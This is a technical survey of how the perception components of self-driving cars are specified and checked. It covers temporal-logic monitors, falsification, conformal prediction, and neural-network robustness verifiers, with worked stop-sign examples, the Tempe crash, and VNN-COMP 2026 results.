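The label rule is a plausible thing to ask of a detector, but nobody derived it from what the car has to do. For the stop sign one can derive a requirement. The car drives at a constant 10 m/s, and the sign comes into view at 40 metres. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can travel 27.5 metres before it has to brake, which takes 2.75 seconds. Suppose that the brakes act at once when a report arrives. The camera takes frames at 0, 0.1, 0.2 seconds and so on, and the last useful one is the frame at 2.7 seconds, when 13 metres remain. At 2.8 seconds only 12 metres remain, and the car stops half a metre past the sign. The perception component must therefore report the sign in at least one of the 28 frames taken from 0 to 2.7 seconds:

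```
x. ◇ ( τ − x ≤ 2.7  ∧  ∃a. C(a) = stop sign )
```

Here x stores the time at which the sign comes into view, and τ is the current time.

The limit of 28 frames depends on the car's speed and on how its control software handles reports. If up to half a second can pass between a report and the next control decision, the car may travel another 5 metres before braking, so the report must come within the first 23 frames. At 15 m/s the car needs 28.1 metres to stop, and even with immediate braking the report must come within the first 8 frames. If the software brakes only after three reports in a row, the third must arrive by 2.7 seconds.

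The "at least one" requirement also depends on the car continuing to brake after a single report. If the software releases the brakes whenever the sign drops out of the list, the specification needs the rule against flicker as well. A component that reports a stop sign in every frame on every road would always meet the deadline, so a complete specification must also limit false reports.

### Why per-frame accuracy is a different quantity

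A detector that finds the sign in only one of the 28 frames still meets the deadline. If it misses the sign in all 28 and then reports it in each of the 12 frames left before the car reaches it, the detector is right in 30% of the 40 frames, but the car overruns the sign.

Over many approaches, the same per-frame accuracy can go with very different failure rates. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 1% of the frames before the deadline, or 280 of the 28,000 such frames in a thousand approaches. If the misses are scattered, the car always stops in time, but if they are concentrated in ten, perhaps because a low sun stood behind the sign each time, the car fails to stop in time on those ten approaches.

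*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car meets a temporal requirement from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector outputs each label for each true class. In the paper's example, a car must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop otherwise. For every state of the car and every possible label, the algorithm looks up the controller's response and adds the label's frequency to the probability of the resulting transition. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Existing software can calculate how likely such a chain is to satisfy a temporal formula.

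The calculation connects per-frame errors with behaviour over time and accounts for errors in either direction, since both can break a requirement. Badithela and colleagues note that designers of safety-critical systems typically tune detectors to miss as little as possible, but find that this is not always the best strategy. A detector tuned that way reports more pedestrians who are not there, and each false report can make the car stop where it must not.

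But the chain multiplies the error rates of successive steps, which treats errors in different frames as independent. For a detector that misses the sign in 10% of frames, this gives a probability of 10⁻²⁸ of missing it in all 28. If the detector instead missed the sign in either every frame of an approach or none, the probability would be 10%. Both cases can produce the same confusion matrix, so the matrix can't be used to tell them apart. Badithela and colleagues mention that detectors can perform very differently in similar scenes, for example when the sun is at a different angle.

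### How labels affected the predicted path in Tempe

In the 2018 Tempe crash, the Uber test vehicle detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Fortune reported that radar observed her first, before she had entered the vehicle's lane. The system failed to predict where she was going, but a test of whether it had detected something at her position would have found little wrong.

The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the system never classified the woman it struck as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing, and whenever the label was "other", the system had no goal from which to predict her path, because it assigned none to objects in that class. According to passages quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the system could not correctly predict her path as the classification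 changed, and its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, when it was too late to brake safely.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues open their paper with this crash to argue for the rule that an object must keep its class, which would have flagged the changing label. A requirement derived from the control task, as for the stop sign, would instead require the system to recognise from an object's predicted path that it is heading into the car's lane, early enough for the car to stop. The system in the Tempe crash violated that requirement too, since it took 4.4 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian to recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

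### Checking recorded runs

An offline monitor checks whether a finished recording satisfies a formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' monitor works backwards from the last frame, because the value of a temporal operator in one frame depends on its value in the next. For instance, "eventually p" is true in a frame if p is true there or if "eventually p" is true one frame later. The monitor saves these values in a table so that it calculates each one only once.

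Monitoring takes more computation when formulas refer to objects. If frames contain up to 5 objects and a formula has 3 nested object variables, the monitor must check up to 5³ = 125 combinations per frame. The problem is PSPACE-hard for the full language, which in practice rules out an algorithm that is fast on every formula. The computation stays manageable for formulas in which no variable appears inside the scope of another freeze operator, if the number of object variables and the size of the spatial parts are limited. The label rule above is one such formula.

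The paper's most useful result is that its monitor found inconsistencies in human labels. The people who annotated KITTI's tracking data marked some objects as "largely occluded". Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a formula requiring that if a high-confidence object far from the edge of the image vanishes in the next frame, its box must overlap with that of another object that could be hiding it. With this formula, their monitor found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, it took less than 2 seconds to find three frames in which a car had gone from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" in a way that did not fit the rest of the labels. A monitor shows only that the data violate the formula, so a person still has to look at the images to see whether the data or the formula is wrong.

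This formula captures part of the requirement that hidden objects continue to exist, since there must be an explanation when something vanishes. Another of their formulas goes further, for two cars in the lanes to the left of the recording vehicle. If one car disappears behind the other, its three-dimensional box must contain no lidar points until the car comes back into view. Four frames from nuScenes, another public collection of drives, satisfy this formula. However, it does not restrict where the empty box may be, and in the 2023 Cruise crash the software was still tracking the pedestrian but had her in the wrong place.

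Engineers can also use such formulas to search archives. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest finding the recordings that violate a requirement and rebuilding those scenes in a simulator. They cite several groups that have developed ways to search such data, including Anderson and colleagues, who developed a pattern language for perception streams.

### What a monitor needs besides the detector's output

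Some of these checks use only what the detector and tracker produce, while others require someone to supply the truth.

| Property | Needed in addition to detections |
|---|---|
| An object keeps its class | Identity across frames |
| Boxes move smoothly | Identity across frames |
| A vanished object was behind another | Identity, and boxes for both objects |
| A visible sign gets reported within 2.7 s | The moment the sign really came into view |
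| The car stops before the sign | The true positions of car and sign |

Checks that need no ground truth quantify only over the objects the detector reports, so a detector that reports nothing trivially satisfies "every object keeps its class." Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects. Checking the deadline for the stop sign requires information about a sign the detector may have missed. A human annotator can provide this for a recording, and a simulator already has it. On the road, a map or a second sensor could provide it, but the check would then be only as reliable as that source.

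### Checking while the car drives

PerceMon checks frames as they arrive. It keeps a buffer that is just long enough for the formula at hand, and it delays its verdict if the formula refers to later frames. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to CARLA, a driving simulator, and monitored the object detector YOLO together with a tracker. Their scenarios include a cyclist crossing a badly lit road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They checked two rules:

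- **Consistent detections.** An object with confidence above 0.8 that is away from the image's edges must already have been there in the previous frame, with confidence above 0.7.
- **Smooth trajectories.** At least 30% of an object's box must overlap with its box in the previous frame.

With 2 objects per frame, each check took about 7 microseconds. With 10 objects, the checks took 0.54 and 0.63 milliseconds, a small fraction of the 100 milliseconds between frames from the stop-sign car's camera. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in a formula, and these rules have only two. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't report how many detection failures the rules caught, so the experiment shows that monitoring is fast enough but not how useful it is.

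The six KITTI frames give some idea of what the rules would catch. The smooth-trajectory rule flags both jumps of object 3. It does not flag object 2 in frame 4, where the identifier moved to another detection, because the new box lies entirely inside the old one. The consistent-detection rule does not flag the missing cyclist, whose confidence never exceeds 0.75. A lower threshold would not help when the cyclist reappears in frame 5, because the rule only checks for the same identifier in the previous frame, where it belongs to a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.80.

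### Scores in place of verdicts

A monitor that outputs yes or no has to apply a threshold to the confidences. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) instead combines them into a score for the whole formula. For "always car", its algorithm multiplies the confidences over time, using logarithms so that the product does not become too small for the computer to represent. STL's satisfaction margin would use the smallest confidence. The product equals the probability that the property holds if the confidences are true probabilities and all frames are independent, which Khare and colleagues admit is rarely the case.

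A product of confidences shrinks as the video gets longer. Six frames with a confidence of 0.9 give 0.53, and seven give 0.48, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5 even though the car is clearly visible in every frame. Khare and colleagues therefore lower the threshold to the score the formula would get if every confidence were 0.5, whenever that score is below 0.5. They report that their method beats the alternatives by more than 16% in balanced accuracy at deciding whether a recording matches a temporal description. The alternatives include large models that take video or audio as input. The method also achieved at least 19% higher mean average precision than existing text-to-video search at finding matching videos in a collection.

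These are good results for search, but the same design choices would be harmful in a safety monitor. For "always a stop sign" over 28 frames, the lowered threshold is 0.5²⁸, or about 4 in a billion. A video with confidence 0.9 in 25 frames and 0.01 in the other three scores about 70 in a billion, so it counts as a match even though the sign goes practically undetected in three frames. The algorithm also averages confidences over short windows, on the grounds that objects do not vanish and reappear within moments. The detector's reports of an object may do so, however, and averaging would hide that flicker from a monitor meant to detect it.

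### Searching for a violation

A monitor can check only recorded runs. Falsification generates runs in a simulator to search for one that violates the property. The engineer chooses what may vary, such as the car's speed, the height of the sun and the tilt of the sign. An optimiser proposes values, the simulator simulates the run with the actual network in the loop, and the optimiser uses the run's satisfaction margin to choose the next values.

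In the stop-sign example, the margin is the distance between the stopped car and the sign. If the first report comes t seconds after the sign appears, the margin is 27.5 − 10t metres. Suppose the first report comes after 1 second under a high sun and after 2.5 seconds under a lower sun. The margin falls from 17.5 to 2.5 metres, so the optimiser tries an even lower sun. If the report then comes after 2.8 seconds, the margin is −0.5 metres, which is a violation. An atom such as "the label is stop sign" would give the optimiser less guidance, because its true-or-false value doesn't show how close a run is to a violation. The falsification studies that Hekmatnejad and colleagues discuss state their requirements in STL and about the vehicle as a whole.

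Rendering images for every candidate run is slow, and in many runs the network's answers make no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore proposed a compositional method, which searches the vehicle model and the images separately. Applied to the stop sign, it works like this:

1. Replace the network with an ideal detector that is always right, and look for violations. A car faster than 17.9 m/s needs more than 40 metres to stop and overruns the sign even so. No improvement to the network would prevent these failures.
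2. Replace the network with a detector that is always wrong. Runs that remain safe, for instance because the car's route ends before the sign, do not depend on the network either.
3. Keep the cases that are safe with the ideal detector and unsafe with the wrong one. Only in these can the network's answers decide the outcome.
4. Search the images that belong to these cases for ones that the network gets wrong. This requires running the network but not the vehicle model.
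5. Put the errors back into the full simulation and check whether the car really overruns the sign.

The last step is necessary because most single errors are harmless. At 10 m/s, the network has to miss 28 frames in a row before the car fails to stop in time. At 15 m/s it takes only 8, so the search is more likely to find a failure at that speed. Badithela and colleagues cite Dreossi and colleagues for the point that some misclassifications are much more likely than others to make the whole system fail.

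Falsification is valuable during development because a successful search produces a specific run that an engineer can replay and examine. The engineer still has to check that the failure also occurs with real images, since the network may have failed because of something peculiar to the simulator's graphics. An unsuccessful search proves very little, because the optimiser may have stopped too early or the parameters the engineer allowed to vary may not have covered the dangerous condition.

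### Predicting a violation during the run

A car on the road would benefit from a warning before the violation happens. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, predict the rest of a run from its beginning and calculate how far to trust the prediction. They treat runs as random draws from an unknown distribution and require a set of independent recorded runs from it. The formula must have finite time bounds. Their direct method has four steps:

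1. Train a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, on some of the recorded runs. It takes the states up to now and outputs the states to come.
2. Apply it to the other k runs, the calibration set. For each one, calculate the satisfaction margin of the predicted run and subtract the margin of the actual run. The difference R is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the k values of R. For a permitted failure probability δ, let C be the value at position p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest.
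4. During a new run, calculate the predicted margin and subtract C. The actual margin is at least this large with probability 1 − δ or more.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, p is 95, so C is the 95th smallest value. Suppose C is 2 metres. If the predictor forecasts that the car will stop 3 metres before the sign, the margin is at least 1 metre with 95% probability. If it forecasts 1.5 metres, the method cannot assure at that probability that the car will stop before the sign, and the car should brake now or alert someone.

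Step 3 works because, if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its R is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 values. It therefore exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration values in at most 5 cases out of 100. The guarantee is valid for any predictor, but a poor one produces large values of R and therefore a large C, which makes the guarantee weak. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which first bounds the errors of the predicted states and then derives the margin from those bounds. They tried both methods on an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. The same ranking argument can bound a perception component's errors for use in a closed-loop proof.

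Small failure probabilities require a lot of data. If p is greater than k, no calibration value is large enough, so C is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Avoiding this takes at least 19 calibration runs for δ = 0.05, 999 for δ = 0.001, and 999,999 for δ = 0.000001. The method also assumes that the states up to now are known. A car that estimates them from camera images could give the predictor the same kind of estimates during calibration, but calculating the actual margins would still require the true positions in those runs.

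The 95% is an average over all runs, as Lindemann and colleagues make clear, and does not apply to the run in progress. If nine runs in ten take place by day, the bound could hold in 99% of daytime runs and only 59% of night-time runs, and the average would still be 95%. One can calibrate separately for night-time, given enough night-time runs, but the same problem arises for rain at night and for every other condition that affects the camera.

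Statistics from finished runs have the same limits. If 3,000 independent test approaches pass without a violation, and they are a fair sample of the approaches the car will make in use, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one approach in a thousand. The network may still miss every stop sign with a sticker in one particular corner, if such signs are rare enough that none appeared in the tests. The conclusion would still be correct, but the car would drive past the first such sign it met.

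## How image-classifier verifiers work, and why their proofs concern one image

Unlike a test, a verifier for neural networks takes a set of images, described by inequalities, and calculates what the network can output for any of them. If the set contains the stop signs with the rare sticker, the proof covers them. But somebody has to write down the set and what the network should do on it, which is difficult for images.

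### A small change should not change the label

In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog. If we had such a definition, we would probably not need a neural network. Most verifiers of image classifiers therefore prove only that small changes to a given image do not change its label.

A classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image to which it gives the label c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

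f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

The margin is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The verifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every image in the box around x₀. A typical radius is 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness by a bound on how far the output may move. That suits a network that outputs a distance, but in a classifier, a small movement can still change the label if two scores are close. They also note that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the definition covers images that are in no dataset. But it covers only images near x₀, which is usually a picture from a test set.

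### Passing ranges through the network

A network with two pixels and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. The first pixel has brightness 0.6 and the second 0.4, and the label is "stop sign" as long as the margin is positive:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2
```

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For the original image, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5.

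Interval bound propagation takes a range for each pixel and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the margin.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| margin | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

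At ε = 0.1 the margin is at least 0.1, which proves that the label holds. At ε = 0.2 the computed range includes negative values, so the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the label still holds because the true minimum of the margin is 0.1.

The method is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same pixels. A value of −0.1 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.1. The first condition requires x₂ to be at least as large as x₁, but the second holds only at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, so no image satisfies both. The same loss makes boxes grow around a rotating set of states, but here it builds up over layers instead of time steps.

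### Keeping track of the pixels

Linear relaxation starts from the same box but bounds the margin by a linear function of the pixels. ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so a neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box is already linear. The method has to approximate only the remaining neurons, which are called unstable.

If the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

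αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.2, h₂ is stable and h₁ is unstable. Replacing h₁ by its lower line gives

margin ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ − 0.7.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals −0.1 + 0.2α. With α = 0 this is −0.1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it is 0.1, the true minimum, so the verifier proves the label.

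CROWN is a family of methods built on this idea. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. A fuller version, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The remaining looseness comes from the gap between the straight lines and the kink in ReLU. In the example, the upper line gives 1.0 for the largest possible margin, while the true value is 0.9. In a deep network, these gaps widen the ranges in later layers, which makes more neurons unstable and adds more gaps.

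### Sets of images

A star set is like a zonotope, with a centre, generators and factors, except that the factors may have to satisfy any list of linear inequalities. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, use whole images as centre and generators, so one star set stands for infinitely many images. (A later extension uses videos.)

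Most of a network's operations map a star set to another star set without approximation. A convolution, which calculates weighted sums over small patches of the image, is linear apart from an added constant. So the verifier applies the full convolution to the star set's centre, and applies it without the constant to each generator. It handles average pooling and fully connected layers the same way.

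ReLU does not. In the example the starting set has centre (0.6, 0.4), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and factors a₁ and a₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. The exact method splits it in two:

- Where a₁ − a₂ ≥ −0.2, h₁ is active and the margin is 0.5 + 2a₁.
- Where a₁ − a₂ ≤ −0.2, h₁ is 0 and the margin is 0.3 + a₁ + a₂.

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds a minimum of 0.1 in both parts. The output is the exact reachable set, but each unstable neuron can double the number of star sets. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, also splits star sets when more than one pixel could be the largest.

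To avoid this growth, an approximate method keeps a single star set and adds a new factor for the neuron's output, with inequalities that confine it to the triangle between ReLU and the upper line. That triangle is the only source of approximation. Linear programming is still slow. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the exact range of every value in a layer of size 224 × 224 × 32 would take about 10 hours at a hundredth of a second per optimisation, so their tool first rules out most candidates with quick estimates.

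The tool could verify VGG16 and VGG19, two large and accurate classifiers of ordinary photographs, on small sets of images derived from known attacks. These sets are much narrower than one in which every pixel may change.

### Splitting into cases

When a faster method's bounds are too loose to settle a box of images, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the box into cases, bounds the margin in each case, and splits further only where the bound is still negative.

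Even plain intervals can prove the classification if the verifier splits the pixel ranges. At ε = 0.2, it can divide the range of x₂ at 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. In the piece from 0.2 to 0.25, h₁ is at least 0.15 and h₂ at least 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.05. Similar calculations show that the margin is also positive in the other four pieces. Splitting every range is infeasible for even a small photograph with 3,072 pixel values, because halving each range once produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

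Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split on the unstable neurons. If h₁ is active, the margin is 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If h₁ is 0, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, and the pixel ranges alone allow it to be as low as −0.1. The verifier must also use the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which holds in this case. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the margin, so the sum is a valid lower bound. With β = 1, this bound is again 2x₁ − 0.7. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers of this kind.

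Given enough time, a verifier that splits on every unstable neuron can settle any question about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors. But 100 unstable neurons allow about 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, so the verifier may time out without an answer.

Several tools first look for a counterexample, which is often quicker than a proof. At ε = 0.3 they would find a counterexample here, because two pixels of brightness 0.3 give a margin of −0.1.

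### What a query can express

Tools in the competition read a network from a file in a standard format called ONNX and the property from a file in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that none exists. For the example at ε = 0.2, the query in version 2.0 looks like this, without the line for the version number:

```
(declare-network f
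  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.8)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.2) (<= X[1] 0.6)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects, and a query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 has a grammar, types and a precise mathematical meaning, which its developers encoded in a proof assistant. Queries can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network.

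Networks run on rounded floating-point numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact, so their proofs may not hold for the network as it runs. Whoever writes the type `real` in the query explicitly accepts that risk.

Version 2.0 can express a statement about a fixed number of frames, because a query can declare several copies of the same network. This one looks for a stop sign that the network reports in one frame and not in the next:

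```
(declare-network frame1
  (declare-input A real [3,480,640])
  (declare-output P real [2]))
(declare-network frame2
  (equal-to frame1)
  (declare-input B real [3,480,640])
  (declare-output Q real [2]))
(assert (> P[0] P[1]))
(assert (<= Q[0] Q[1]))
```

Expressing the stop-sign car's deadline, which requires a report in at least one of 28 frames, would take 28 copies of the network and about 26 million pixel values. The query language cannot express an "always" with no end time, because it has no temporal operators or quantifiers and a query can list only finitely many networks.

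A more basic problem is that nothing in the two-frame query connects image A with image B, so a verifier can return a photograph of a stop sign followed by one of an empty road. A useful query needs another assertion describing which images can follow A. The language provides comparisons, sums and products of individual values, and nobody knows how to write "the car has moved forward one metre" as a short formula of that kind over pixel values.

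### What the competition tested in 2026

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, which had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

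| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by 1/255 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera position or angle |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them |

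Parameter count alone is a poor guide to verification difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny because their architecture is hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout scores none, and a wrong answer loses 150. These rules favour sound tools, but a tool loses points for a false proof only if somebody can show it is false. Some benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers, some of which have counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. This is sensible because not every developer claims that their tool is sound. SobolBox, for example, bounds the output by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

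Figures for one of the new benchmarks show the trade-off in making classifiers robust. Its author trained classifiers with special methods that make them easier to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
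|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Even when a network is trained for certification, a third of the CIFAR-10 images have no certificate at a radius of two brightness steps. Increasing the radius to eight steps also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

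One benchmark uses traffic-sign networks that recognise up to 96% of the German signs in their test set. Its 45 instances come from checking three photographs for each of three networks at five radii, so together they cover only the surroundings of nine photographs.

### A probabilistic check of an object detector

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the tool that uses star sets, uses a probabilistic method for networks on which sound analysis doesn't finish. The paper tests the method on TinyYOLO, a simplified object detector from the 2023 competition. The property requires at least one bounding box to still identify the same object with sufficient confidence when the image changes slightly.

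The method trains a simpler substitute for the network and measures the substitute's errors on random samples. It calculates an error bound from those measurements, using the kind of ranking argument that Lindemann and colleagues use to predict whether a run will violate a formula. It then uses the bound to enlarge the substitute's reachable set. Tumlin and colleagues tested three of the benchmark's 72 properties, chosen at random, with ε = 1/255. All three passed, each taking 111 to 132 seconds and 9,230 calibration samples.

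With at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of calibration samples, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the calculated set. The sample size fits this guarantee exactly if the bound is the second-largest of the 9,230 errors. That bound covers less than 99.9% of inputs only if at most one sample came from the 0.1% of inputs with the largest errors. On average about nine samples do, and the probability that at most one does is just under 0.1%.

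So a pass means that at most one in a thousand random variations of the photograph breaks the property, unless the calibration samples were unusually favorable by chance. A sound proof would mean that none does. The difference matters if someone deliberately searches for a variation that breaks the property, or if real disturbances are distributed differently from the random ones. Tumlin and colleagues call the experiment a feasibility demonstration, which is a fair description because it covers only three properties.

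### From one frame to the next

Suppose engineers had a sound certificate for every frame of a recorded approach to a stop sign. These certificates would rule out flicker if successive frames never differed by more than 2ε in any pixel value. The image halfway between two successive frames would then lie in both certified boxes, and because it has only one label, both frames must have that label. The label would therefore stay the same throughout the video.

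A video from a moving car changes much faster. For example, a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels might film a sign 75 centimetres wide, centred 3 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. As the car moves from 40 metres away to 39, the left edge of the sign moves from 45.9 to 47.1 pixels right of the image centre. The column of pixels between 46 and 47 changes from sign to background. If the sign and background differ by 100 steps of brightness, the change is 25 times what the overlap argument allows at ε = 2/255.

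Describing the camera's motion directly seems more promising, as the MetaRoom benchmark does. Its certificates cover a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The stop-sign car moves a metre between frames, so covering that distance would take about 50,000 such certificates placed end to end, for one unchanging scene. Larger movements may well be provable, but the benchmark gives each pixel its own range over the whole movement, and so includes many images that no camera position produces.

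The car also could not verify each image as it arrives. The competition allows 100 seconds each for many of its small photographs, and the car's camera takes 1,000 frames in that time.

Labels do change between similar frames. The detector in the KITTI recording switched an object's label from cyclist to pedestrian and back within 0.08 seconds. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) collected sets of neighbouring video frames that people had judged to look alike. They counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on every frame in a set. Compared with its accuracy on a single frame from each set, the median classifier lost 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. These networks are several years old, and newer ones may be steadier.

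Such behaviour can occur even when every frame has a certificate. Local robustness compares an image only with nearby images, so one frame can be robustly labelled "cyclist" and the next "pedestrian". Cordeiro and colleagues also describe global robustness, which applies to all inputs, not just those near a test image. No classifier with more than one label can give both images in every nearby pair the same label, since some pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary between labels. One version they cite therefore allows the label to change near the boundary. That version still covers only pairs of images that are close together, so it would not cover the frames from the car, which are further apart.

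A label that never changes may still be wrong. A classifier that outputs "no sign" for every image is locally robust at every image and any radius, and its label never flickers, but a car relying on it would drive past every stop sign. Certified accuracy rules out this case on a test set, where a person has labelled each image, but images from a new road have no such labels. Certificates would not help with the sign hidden behind a truck either, because they would only show that the label "no sign" is stable for each image.

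## Verifying networks that take a sequence as input

A network that receives earlier images along with the current one still has evidence of the stop sign when a truck hides it, so "stop sign" can still be the right answer. Most existing proofs for such networks concern a simpler property, local robustness, extended from images to sequences. The verifier proves that small changes to a recorded sequence do not change the label the network gives it.

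### A window of frames or a memory

A 3D convolutional network takes a fixed number of frames, say 30, as a single input. Each filter covers a patch of the image across several successive frames, so it can respond to movement. The network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs, as an image classifier does, so the same verification methods apply. The size of the input makes them harder to apply, since 30 frames from the stop-sign car's camera contain 27.6 million numbers. At 10 frames per second, the input also covers only three seconds, so a sign that has been hidden for that long no longer appears in it.

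A recurrent network takes one frame at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates with every frame:

h_t = σ(W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t + b)

Here x_t is frame t and h_t is the memory after that frame. W, U and b are fixed numbers learned in training, and σ is ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh. A final layer computes the class scores from the memory. Information can stay in the memory for any number of frames, but the verifier has to handle a loop.

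The network's memory plays the same role as the state of a hybrid system, because the current memory and the next frame together determine the next memory. But the numbers in the memory have no assigned meaning, unlike state variables such as position and speed.

A memory of one number shows how this works. Suppose an image network gives each frame a score s_t between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like a frame with a stop sign, and the memory follows

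h_t = ReLU(0.8·h_{t−1} + s_t − 0.2), starting from h₀ = 0.

The component reports a sign whenever its memory h_t is at least 1. After 20 frames with a score of 0.8, the memory is at 2.97. If a truck then blocks the view and the score drops to 0, the memory falls to 2.17, 1.54, 1.03 and 0.62 over the next four frames. The component keeps reporting the hidden sign for three frames and stops in the fourth.

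### Unrolling the loop

For a fixed number of frames, a verifier can unroll the recurrent network by making one copy per frame and connecting the copies through the memory. The result is an ordinary network without a loop. Deciding whether a ReLU network of this kind can violate a property is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time on some networks. Unrolling also makes the network large. With 64 memory cells and the 28 frames the stop-sign car has before its deadline, the memory alone has up to 1,792 unstable neurons.

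Several tools unroll the network and analyze it with star sets. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) does this for audio classifiers that use LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network in which learned gates control what the memory keeps. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) applies star sets to time series of varying length. Both extend NNV, the tool whose latest version could check an object detector only probabilistically.

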